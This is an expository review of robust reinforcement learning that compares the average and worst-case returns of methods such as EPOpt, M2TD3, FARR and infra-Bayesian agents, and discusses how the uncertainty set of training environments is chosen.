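An exact optimiser of average performance can never do worse on average than an exact optimiser of worst-case performance, and the reverse holds for the worst case, provided that both search the same set of policies and that the test uses the same environments and probabilities as the training. The two can also tie, because one policy may be best on both measures, in which case robustness doesn't reduce average performance. Published results often seem to contradict this. When they do, either an optimiser missed its optimum, the measurements were noisy, or the test differed from the training.

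If the designer allows mixtures, the frontier never bends inwards, because mixing can always fill in the straight line between two points. For example, a robot that picks P with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.4 at the start of each episode has a mean return of 78 and a worst case of 38, which is on the line between P and Q. Each additional point of worst-case return therefore requires giving up at least as much average return as the one before.

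### An exact frontier for machine maintenance

Xu and Mannor calculate a whole frontier for a machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps it running, in which case it may wear further. The running cost and the uncertainty about it both rise with wear. The nominal running cost is both the midpoint of the possible range and the expected cost, so the nominal total is an average in this example.

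The policy with the lowest expected cost has an expected total of 16.79 and a worst case of 29.28, compared with 18.76 and 25.68 for the most robust policy. The most robust policy therefore raises expected cost by 12 per cent and lowers the worst case by 12 per cent. Given the frontier's shape, an operator who accepts half the increase gets at least half the reduction.

To find the points in between, Xu and Mannor maximise

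λ · (nominal performance) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case performance)

for every λ between 0 and 1 in a single calculation. They prove that every efficient policy is optimal for some λ, so the operator can look at the whole curve before choosing. They also simulated each policy with 300 random draws of the running costs. Policies near the nominal end did well on the mean cost, but worse on measures that penalise large costs heavily.

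This calculation is exact because only the costs are uncertain. For neural networks, nobody knows the true frontier, and experiments show only the results of particular training runs.

### Average and worst-case returns of trained policies

The hopping robot experiment by Rajeswaran and colleagues (2016) is the clearest example of gaining robustness with little loss of average performance. Their method, EPOpt, trains on the worst fraction ε of rollouts, and the table shows returns over a grid of masses, frictions and other physical parameters.

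| ε | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces the mean by 5 per cent and more than doubles the 10th percentile. The median also falls by 5 per cent, so the robot moves slightly more slowly in environments it already handled well.

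At ε = 0.05, both the mean and the 10th percentile are lower than at 0.1. The 5th percentile is 44 points higher, so the policy may be slightly better on the worst twentieth of environments, which it was trained to improve. But the median drops by 347 points, a large loss for such a small gain.

Training on the whole distribution with ε = 1, instead of only at the mean parameter values, gave a much larger improvement and raised both the mean return and the 10th percentile. The policy trained only at the mean values had a mean return of 1,710 and a 10th percentile of 414.

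Jiang and colleagues obtained much worse results from training on only the worst tenth of environments. In 2021 they compared this approach with domain randomisation and with their own method, MRPO, which keeps some of the better environments. The first three columns of figures give mean return, and the last three give mean return in the worst tenth of environments.

| Task | Mean, domain randomisation | Mean, worst tenth only | Mean, MRPO | Worst tenth, domain randomisation | Worst tenth, worst tenth only | Worst tenth, MRPO |
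|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,305 | 1,213 | 2,065 | about 1,700 | 1,069 | 1,878 |
| Hopper | 2,250 | 1,903 | 2,257 | 1,254 | 1,440 | 2,048 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,970 | 1,810 | 2,537 | 1,883 | 1,279 | 2,167 |
| Double pendulum | 8,253 | 9,222 | 9,185 | 1,355 | 5,450 | 5,137 |

In Walker2d, HalfCheetah and a task where a cart balances a pole, training on the worst tenth of environments gave a lower return in the worst tenth than domain randomisation did. In Walker2d and HalfCheetah, domain randomisation's return in its worst tenth was even higher than the average return from worst-tenth training. The policies trained on the worst tenth were far from the best achievable trade-off between average and worst-case return, so they did not gain robustness in exchange for their lower average return.

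In the double pendulum task, training on the worst tenth gave both a higher mean and a far better worst tenth than domain randomisation, even though domain randomisation optimises the mean.

The largest of these comparisons, by Tanabe and colleagues in 2022, covers 19 tasks. M2TD3, which searches for the worst simulator parameters, had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation in 13 tasks. Its average return was lower in seven of those 13, as the frontier would suggest, and higher in the other six. In the remaining six tasks, both its worst-case and average returns were lower. The table gives examples of all three outcomes.

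| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, domain randomisation | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 parameters | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 parameters | 2,610 | 2,120 | 4,350 | 5,790 |
| Cart and pole, 2 parameters | 356 | 57 | 613 | 918 |
| Hopper, 2 parameters | 533 | 468 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
| Walker, 2 parameters | 3,140 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
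| HalfCheetah, narrow range of friction | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

The trade-off between average and worst-case performance varies widely. For the four-legged Ant, the average was 14 per cent lower and the worst case was two and a half times as high. For HalfCheetah with two parameters, the average was 25 per cent lower and the worst case was only 23 per cent higher.

### Why worst-case training can lose on the worst case

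Chance accounts for most of the exceptions in Tanabe's results. In five of the six tasks where M2TD3 won on both measures, its lead on the average was no more than about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference. In four of the six where it lost on both, its deficit in the worst case was less than one standard error. (Chance also weakens the evidence in M2TD3's favour, because only seven of its 13 wins on the worst case exceed two standard errors.)

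Two exceptions are much too large to be due to chance. One is HalfCheetah with a narrow range of friction, where domain randomisation scored 6,760 at its worst friction value, while M2TD3 averaged only 6,000. Much better policies for the worst case clearly existed, but M2TD3 did not find them. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising for the worst case is generally less stable than optimising for the average.

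Even a small loss from unstable training is more likely to outweigh the benefit of a worst-case method when the range of environments is narrow, because there is less to gain. A policy's worst case can't exceed its own average, so it can't exceed the highest achievable average either. If domain randomisation's average of 8,110 on the narrow range were the highest possible, a perfect worst-case method could improve on domain randomisation's worst case by at most 1,350. The corresponding limit for the full range of friction is 2,740.

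The other large exception is the hopper with two parameters, where domain randomisation had a lower average return than M2TD3. This is probably due mostly to the critics rather than the objectives. M2TD3's critic takes the mass and friction as inputs, but the critic used for domain randomisation predicts returns without them. This difference may also explain some of M2TD3's advantage in other tasks. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same critic.

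Discarding rollouts can also keep training from reaching the optimum. In Jiang's experiments, domain randomisation used all 100 rollouts in each update, while worst-tenth training used only ten. At ε = 0.05, EPOpt uses 12 of its 240. Small batches make the gradient noisy, and the policy could often have learned skills from the discarded rollouts that it also needs in the bad environments. For example, a robot that has not yet learned to walk on good ground gains little from practising on ice. In Walker2d, MRPO kept more of the better environments and scored 1,878 in the worst tenth, compared with 1,069 for training on the worst tenth alone.

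Training a policy only on its failures also hurts exploration, so EPOpt starts with ε = 1. The worst-case objective can therefore be right for the final policy but work poorly early in training.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) suggests that some earlier policies were far from the frontier. It breaks worst-case training into a series of ordinary problems, each with fixed dynamics. On the hopper with two parameters, its two versions had worst-case returns of 3,358 and 3,268, about six times M2TD3's 533. These worst cases are higher than the averages of both M2TD3 and domain randomisation, so the new policies beat the old ones on both measures. The paper's figures for M2TD3 match those published by Tanabe and colleagues, so part of the gap could come from differences in set-up. The new method did worse than M2TD3 on the Ant with two parameters, where its better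 version reached 2,270, compared with M2TD3's 4,130.

### Compromise objectives

A designer who cares about both measures can optimise a weighted sum:

(1 − w) · mean + w · minimum

With weight w on the worst case, policy P scores 80 − 60w and Q scores 75 − 10w, so Q leads once w exceeds 0.1. A small weight is enough because Q's average return is only 5 points lower than P's. A weighted sum also keeps every environment in the training data, since each one still counts towards the mean.

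The minimum is hard to estimate because it depends on a single environment. As Jiang and colleagues note, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik proposed in 2020 combining the average with the tail average instead. With ε = 1/2 and a weight w on the tail average, P scores 80 − 20w and Q scores 75 − 5w, so Q leads only when w exceeds a third. The right weight therefore depends on which measure of bad outcomes the designer uses. Hiraoka and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by setting a limit on the tail loss, which may be easier when a machine has to meet a known safety standard.

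A tail average on its own is also a compromise, but its effect on trained policies can be erratic. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried eight values of ε, and the policies trained with ε = 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05 each had a worse mean and a worse 10th percentile than one of the other policies. It therefore makes sense to train with several values, plot the results and discard any policy that another beats on both measures.

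SoftM2TD3, which trains on all five of M2TD3's candidate environments, had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation in 15 of the 19 tasks, compared with 13 for M2TD3. Its average return was higher than M2TD3's in only nine tasks, fewer than one would expect. Its worst-case return was higher than M2TD3's in nine tasks and lower in ten. The softer objective seems to have made training a little more reliable without clearly shifting the policies towards better average performance.

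MRPO's results are more encouraging. It had a higher return than domain randomisation in the worst tenth of environments in all six of Jiang's tasks. Its average return was lower in only two tasks, by 10 per cent in Walker2d and 15 per cent in HalfCheetah.

*Fast and Robust* (2025) reports a similar result for PDTS, a method that concentrates training on difficult environments while keeping the selection diverse. In a moon-landing game and two robot-arm tasks, its return in the worst tenth of environments was more than 8 per cent higher than with average-case training, and 73 per cent higher in the moon-landing game. Its average return was comparable to the best that average-case training achieved, and in two of the tasks it reached that level with 2.4 and 1.3 times fewer training steps. Training on hard environments can evidently speed up learning in general, provided that it isn't limited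 to them.

### Newer comparisons

In *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the pattern since Tanabe's. They trained each method ten times on five simulated robots, with three uncertain parameters per robot. They scaled the results so that ordinary training in a single reference environment scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

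| Robot | Worst case, domain randomisation | Worst case, RARL | Average, domain randomisation | Average, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | 2.31 | −1.30 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.99 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.35 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case score on every robot except HalfCheetah, and domain randomisation had the best average on all five. In Tanabe's three-parameter results, M2TD3 also had a better worst-case score than domain randomisation on every robot except HalfCheetah. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so well balanced that it hardly needs cautious training. The scores vary a lot between training runs. For the humanoid, the spread in M2TD3's worst-case score is more than three times the distance from 0 to 1, so that result is very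 weak evidence.

RARL, which trains against an adversary that disturbs the robot at every step, had a much worse trade-off between worst-case and average performance. Compared with training in one environment, it improved the worst case on all five robots but lowered the average on three of them. M2TD3 improved both measures. The measured loss in average performance can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the baseline is domain randomisation or a policy trained in only one environment.

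The ranking of methods also depends on the test. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024), the physical parameters drift at a limited speed during the episode. Under these conditions, domain randomisation had a better worst case than M2TD3 and RARL on all five robots. This does not contradict the argument about exact optimisers, because M2TD3 had trained for parameters that stay fixed. A version of M2TD3 trained against drifting parameters beat domain randomisation on four of the five robots.

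*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests a much wider range of conditions, with over 60 tasks and disturbances to the robot's observations, its actions and how its surroundings behave. Both standard and robust methods often deteriorated under these disturbances. The paper mostly reports performance in the environment where the policy is used, rather than the average and minimum over a set of environments, so its results do not show how much average performance is lost by improving the worst case. One method for safe walking performed better when it was disturbed during both training and testing than when it was not disturbed at all. This fits the earlier finding by Pinto and colleagues that training against an adversary can improve performance even in undisturbed conditions.

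In another recent experiment, the robust policy lost almost no performance near the nominal environment. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) tests a pendulum whose motor sometimes pushes the wrong way. The nominal probability of this is 10 per cent, and the robust method allows for up to 25 per cent. When the motor pushed the wrong way 5 per cent of the time or never, the robust and nominal policies scored similarly. At 25 per cent, the robust policy scored about 129 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 95 to 164).

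There are also theoretical results for linear control, where a designer estimates a machine's dynamics from N samples and then designs a controller. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that the excess cost of robust control shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where earlier bounds gave only 1/√N. The bound for domain randomisation is still better once N is large, and the paper conjectures that this gap is real and results from robust control's caution. With few samples, caution helps, because robust control can stabilise the machine from a rough estimate when a controller designed as if the estimate were exact may still fail.

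*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) still describes many robust methods as giving up nominal performance for conservative guarantees. Average-case training can have a similar drawback. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested domain randomisation over ranges of four widths, each centred on the nominal environment. A narrow range often did better than no randomisation, but widening the range could reduce the gain.

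Other results suggest that better training can recover some of the lost performance. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a step to methods that guard against a wrongly specified reward. The extra step raised the average return over its test tasks, measured by the original reward, by 17.6 per cent with one version of the robust objective and by 39.0 per cent with another. Unless the step made the policies less robust, the older methods had been losing that much to poor optimisation.

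*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a worst-case method achieved the best average score on a standard benchmark, ahead of methods that target a percentile. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything out, so they guard against errors in a learned model of the dynamics. An ordinary optimiser tends to exploit those errors, and planning for the worst plausible model prevents some of that. The benchmark tests agents in the one real environment for each task and averages the scores over tasks, so the result does not conflict with the frontier.

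## Which environments should the policy be made robust to?

Any frontier between average and worst-case return holds only for the environments used to measure it. Policy Q earns at least 65 in A to D, for example, but that minimum may not hold in a different environment. An uncertainty set that is too narrow may leave out the environment where the policy will be deployed, while the policy gives up reward to guard against conditions it will never meet if the set is too wide.

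### How large should the set be?

One option is to let data determine the size of the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, such as those within a fixed distance of an estimate. Suppose a robot slipped in 10 of 100 recorded steps. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of slipping runs from about 4 to 16 per cent, and the designer could train for the worst value, 16 per cent. With 1,000 slips in 10,000 steps, the interval shrinks to between 9.4 and 10.6 per cent. But the interval covers only the error from limited data, so it gives no protection if the robot moves to a wetter floor.

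A suitable size is harder to judge when distance is measured by relative entropy. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary that can change the next-state probabilities for each state and action separately, up to a relative entropy of δ. Suppose crossing a wet patch ends in a fall 1 per cent of the time. The table shows how far the adversary can raise that probability.

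| Radius δ | Highest probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.14 | 10% |
| 1.6 | 50% |
| 4.6 or more | 100% |

Making a next state of probability p certain takes a relative entropy of log(1/p), which is 4.6 for p = 0.01. Once δ reaches this value for the smallest positive transition probability in the whole process, robust dynamic programming reduces to

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ min v(s′) ]

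where the minimum runs over every next state that is possible in the nominal model. Only the worst possible next state counts, and its probability no longer matters. A path with a 1 per cent risk of falling scores the same as one with a 50 per cent risk, if they are otherwise alike. Wang and colleagues call such sets overly pessimistic.

Even a wide relative-entropy uncertainty set leaves out any hazard missing from the simulator, because the adversary can only reweight transitions that are already possible there.

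The radius also affects how much data the program needs. At a very small radius, learning a robust policy takes about as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. At intermediate radii, the number can grow faster than exponentially in δ. Past the threshold, the number no longer depends on the accuracy required, because the program only has to learn which next states are possible.

### Leaving out environments that nobody can solve

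The robot with a dead motor showed how a single impossible environment can make the worst-case objective useless. A designer can delete such environments from a short list, but not from millions of simulated warehouse layouts, some of which block the only path to a shelf. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, therefore let the training program find them. In their method, FARR, the designer chooses a return λ, and an environment counts as feasible if some policy can earn at least λ there. The adversary tries to minimise

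J(π,e) if J*(e) ≥ λ, and C otherwise

where C is larger than any return the policy could earn. An infeasible environment is then always a bad choice for the adversary. Lanier and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the game without the infeasible environments.

The result depends on λ. The best returns in environments A to E are 100, 100, 100, 70 and 0. With λ = 50, FARR drops only E, and Q has the best worst case among P, Q and R. With λ = 80, FARR also drops D, and P has the best worst case even though it earns only 20 in D. Lanier and colleagues recommend setting λ to the lowest return an ideal policy would get in any environment encountered in use. Choosing this value requires some knowledge of the task.

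The program stores a growing collection of policies and environments, and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the return of every stored policy in every stored environment, and enter C for the infeasible ones.
2. Treat the resulting table as a game, and find a mix of policies and a mix of environments such that neither side gains by changing its mix.
3. Train a new policy against the mix of environments, and store it.
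4. Draw new environments at random, train a specialist in each to estimate J*(e), and store the environments.

In use, the program draws one policy from the final mix at the start of each episode.

One test, Lava World, uses a five-by-five grid where a policy starts on a small platform surrounded by lava and searches for a goal it cannot see. The policy receives a penalty of 1 for each step that does not reach the goal, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into lava carries a penalty of 15 and ends the episode. Some goals lie in the lava, where no policy can reach them, and setting λ = −10 excludes these goals.

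An ordinary worst-case adversary always put the goal in the lava. The policy learned to jump in immediately, because this loses less reward than searching for 20 steps. Domain randomisation led to the same behaviour, because most goals were in the lava. A regret-based adversary mostly chose reachable goals, but not in the proportions that would make the policy robust. FARR had the best worst-case return over the reachable goals.

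Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated robots, with an adversary that chose the distribution of random horizontal pushes. The ordinary worst-case adversary made the tasks virtually impossible, and training failed. FARR produced robust policies for all three robots at each of three values of λ. Domain randomisation and the regret-based method sometimes did well, as with the hopper at λ = 600, but at other settings their policies performed poorly in some feasible environment. The paper plots these results as curves and does not list final returns.

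The comparison favours FARR because it measures the worst case over exactly the set that λ defines, and the other methods did not use λ. Deciding which environments belong in the test set also took 847 training runs per robot, with seven specialists trained at each of 121 settings.

FARR's own feasibility estimates are less rigorous. If a specialist fails to learn a difficult but solvable task, FARR excludes that environment, and the shared policy isn't trained to handle it. FARR also finds environments by random search, so it can miss rare bad ones.

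*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in tasks where the aim is to avoid failure. For example, a car that enters an extreme snowstorm at high speed will lose traction whatever the policy does. The method searches for the largest set of conditions in which safety is possible, while training a policy to be safe throughout that set.

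### Tests outside the training range

A policy can sometimes handle variation that was absent from its training. Rajeswaran and colleagues used EPOpt to train a hopper with varying friction, damping and joint inertia, but with the torso mass fixed at 6. The policy still handled a broad range of masses, though not as well as one trained with varying mass too. This may be because, as Pinto and colleagues argue, many physical differences act like extra forces, so training on one kind can help with another.

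Jiang and colleagues tested policies at lower frictions and densities than any used in training. Density ranged from 750 to 1,250 in training and from 1 to 750 in testing.

| Robot | Friction in training | Friction in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.2 to 2.5 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Hopper | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 to 2.25 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

MRPO kept a high return over a larger part of the test range than domain randomisation or training on the worst tenth of environments. All the policies got worse as friction fell, but the unfamiliar densities affected them much less. The width of the set therefore matters more for some parameters than for others.

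Jiang and colleagues conclude that both average and worst-case performance in training matter for performance in unseen environments. Their evidence is limited. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, worst-tenth training did worse than domain randomisation even within the training range, so its poor results outside that range may come from poor training.

### Updating the set with real data

A designer who starts with the wrong environments can correct the mistake with data from the real system. Rajeswaran and colleagues do this in rounds:

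1. Train a robust policy on the current environment distribution.
2. Run it for an episode on the real system.
3. Draw many candidate environments, and weight each by how probable it makes the observed transitions, times its probability under the current distribution, divided by the probability of drawing it.
4. Fit a new distribution to the weighted candidates.

They tested this with a second simulated hopper in place of a real one, and gave it a mass and friction that were very unlikely under the initial distribution. After five episodes on this target, the return passed 2,500, roughly enough to hop for a whole episode without falling. After 11 episodes the policy was good. Training from scratch on the target with TRPO would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. (These figures leave out the many rollouts in the training simulator.)

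A few episodes can be enough because every step provides evidence. If one candidate mass makes each transition 1 per cent more probable than another, the evidence favours it by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. For the same reason, the program can assign almost all the probability to a wrong candidate if none of them matches the real robot. The method also needs candidates near the truth, so Rajeswaran and colleagues drew them uniformly from the whole range in this test. Covering the whole range takes a lot of computation when many parameters are uncertain.

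EPOpt has to retrain its policy after each round. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a policy that takes the uncertainty set as an input, so the set can change during an episode without retraining. In its method, SIRSA, several networks predict the hidden parameters from recent states, actions and rewards. The mean of the predictions becomes the centre of the new set, and their standard deviation becomes its width. The policy maximises the tail average over the current set.

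For example, a robot has to put a peg into one of two boxes, and only small pegs fit the nearer one. After a few movements, the robot can work out how far each command moves its arm, but it cannot learn the peg's size without trying to insert the peg. SIRSA can narrow the set of environments to those that match the arm's movements, while keeping the policy cautious about the peg's size.

The table gives returns over 20 new uncertainty sets, with 50 environments sampled from each. "Worst" is the lowest return among the 50 environments, averaged over the sets. The identification method narrows the set as SIRSA does, but maximises the average return.

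| Method | Peg, worst | Peg, average | HalfCheetah, worst | HalfCheetah, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, trained for one wide set | 43 | 75 | 2,272 | 2,717 |
| EPOpt, with the set as an input | 71 | 97 | 3,806 | 4,477 |
| Identification, average objective | 74 | 101 | 3,774 | 4,393 |
| SIRSA | 83 | 110 | 4,146 | 4,872 |

Much of the gap in the first two rows of the table probably comes from poor training rather than from the caution of preparing for too wide a set. On HalfCheetah, ordinary EPOpt earned 1,516 even when tested on the widest set, which it had trained for. The version with the set as an input earned 3,360 there.

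When the initial set did not contain the true environment, SIRSA and the identification method lost performance more slowly than methods that kept the initial set. However, SIRSA is not guaranteed to find the true environment. If its networks predict similar but wrong parameter values, the set narrows around those values. Training also requires the true parameters of every training environment, and the policy does not take actions just to learn more about the parameters.

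### Learning from a few environments

A simulator can produce any number of environments, but a designer who works from hospital records may have data from only two or three, and the worst of these may be a poor guide to the worst case after deployment. V-REx aims to extrapolate beyond its training environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that maximising worst-case performance when some environments are unobserved is impossible without further assumptions, and they set out conditions under which a different approach from V-REx provably succeeds.

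In a simplified version of their example, a doctor chooses between two treatments that earn rewards U and −U, where U is a hidden genetic factor. The doctor sees only a test result X = γU + noise, and γ differs between hospitals. U and the noise are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. One policy gives the first treatment when X is positive and the second when X is negative, while the other policy ignores X.

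| Policy | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X | 0.56 | 0.36 | −0.56 |
| Ignores X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the training hospitals have γ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the worst-case objective selects the policy that uses X, with a minimum of 0.36. That policy does harm at a hospital with γ = −1.

Saengkyongam and colleagues look for observed variables whose relationship with the reward is the same in every training environment, and let the policy use only those. In the example, the average reward of the first treatment rises by 0.5 per unit of X where γ = 1 and by 0.4 where γ = 0.5. With enough data, their method would reject X. It relies on three main assumptions:

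- Environments differ only in the patients' observed and hidden characteristics. The same patient would respond to a treatment in the same way everywhere.
- Some set of observed variables has a stable relationship with the reward in every environment.
- Any relationship that is stable across the training environments is also stable in all the others.

In every environment, the resulting policy then does at least as well as giving all patients the same treatment. Its worst-case return is the best possible under two further assumptions. First, every hidden variable must affect the reward directly. Second, for each environment there must be another that looks the same in the observed data, but where the unreliable variables carry no information about the hidden ones. Without such environments, a policy that used X might do better everywhere.

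The assumption about training environments is hard to check. If the two hospitals had γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, the average reward would rise by 0.4 per unit of X in both, and only the scatter around the average would differ. A test that compared averages would wrongly accept X.

In simulations with two or six training environments, the policy based on the stable variable had limited regret in new environments. A policy that used both variables could have much larger regret, especially in environments far from the training ones. With the same total amount of data, the test for stability worked better with six environments than with two. These results are for contextual bandits, in which each decision earns an immediate reward and does not affect later states. The guarantees therefore do not cover tasks in which actions affect later states, such as controlling a walking robot.

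### Hypotheses without probabilities

Bayesian methods such as EPOpt's updating start from a probability for every environment, and they can perform badly if that starting guess is wrong. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built agents that use probabilities only where there is a good basis for them. Their framework, infra-Bayesianism, comes from theoretical work on AI safety. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, assigns no probabilities to them, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over the set. Each hypothesis can still contain ordinary probabilities.

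Learning needs a special rule, because worst-case reasoning can contradict an earlier plan, as in Beukman and colleagues' example of a 100-dollar bet after a clue that is 99 per cent reliable. The infra-Bayesian update multiplies each hypothesis's expected return by the probability it gave to the observation, then adds the return expected from the observations that did not occur. After a clue that points to environment 1, the scores for following it are

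environment 1: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−100) = 98
environment 2: 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 100 = 98

Betting at random scores −1 and 99. Its lowest score is −1, so the agent follows the clue.

The first test of worst-case behaviour is a two-armed bandit in which each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and may change at every step in an unknown way. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, compared with up to 0.5 for a Bayesian agent whose prior leads it to pull arm 1. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

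Another test uses Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. A predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always holds 1 dollar. When the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box pays more on average, and the agent does this. It knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test shows how it chooses rather than how it handles an unknown environment.

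In the most informative experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm is a trap because it also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

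| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the agent's beliefs, barely helped when the prior was wrong. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm almost every time, and its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's.

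The wrong prior in this test is extreme. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off in about 1 per cent of pulls. If a risky world has probability q, the better arm is then worth 0.7 − 10q, which is less than 0.3 once q exceeds 0.04. A Bayesian agent that gave a risky world a prior probability of 10 per cent would also have avoided the trap once it knew which arm was better. The experiment shows an advantage over a Bayesian agent that is confident and wrong, but not over one with a moderately cautious prior.

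The agents handle only problems in which the state doesn't change, the number of outcomes is finite and the set of hypotheses is small. Aryal and colleagues leave larger hypothesis sets, continuous states and neural networks to future work. Their bounds still allow regret to grow in proportion to the number of steps.
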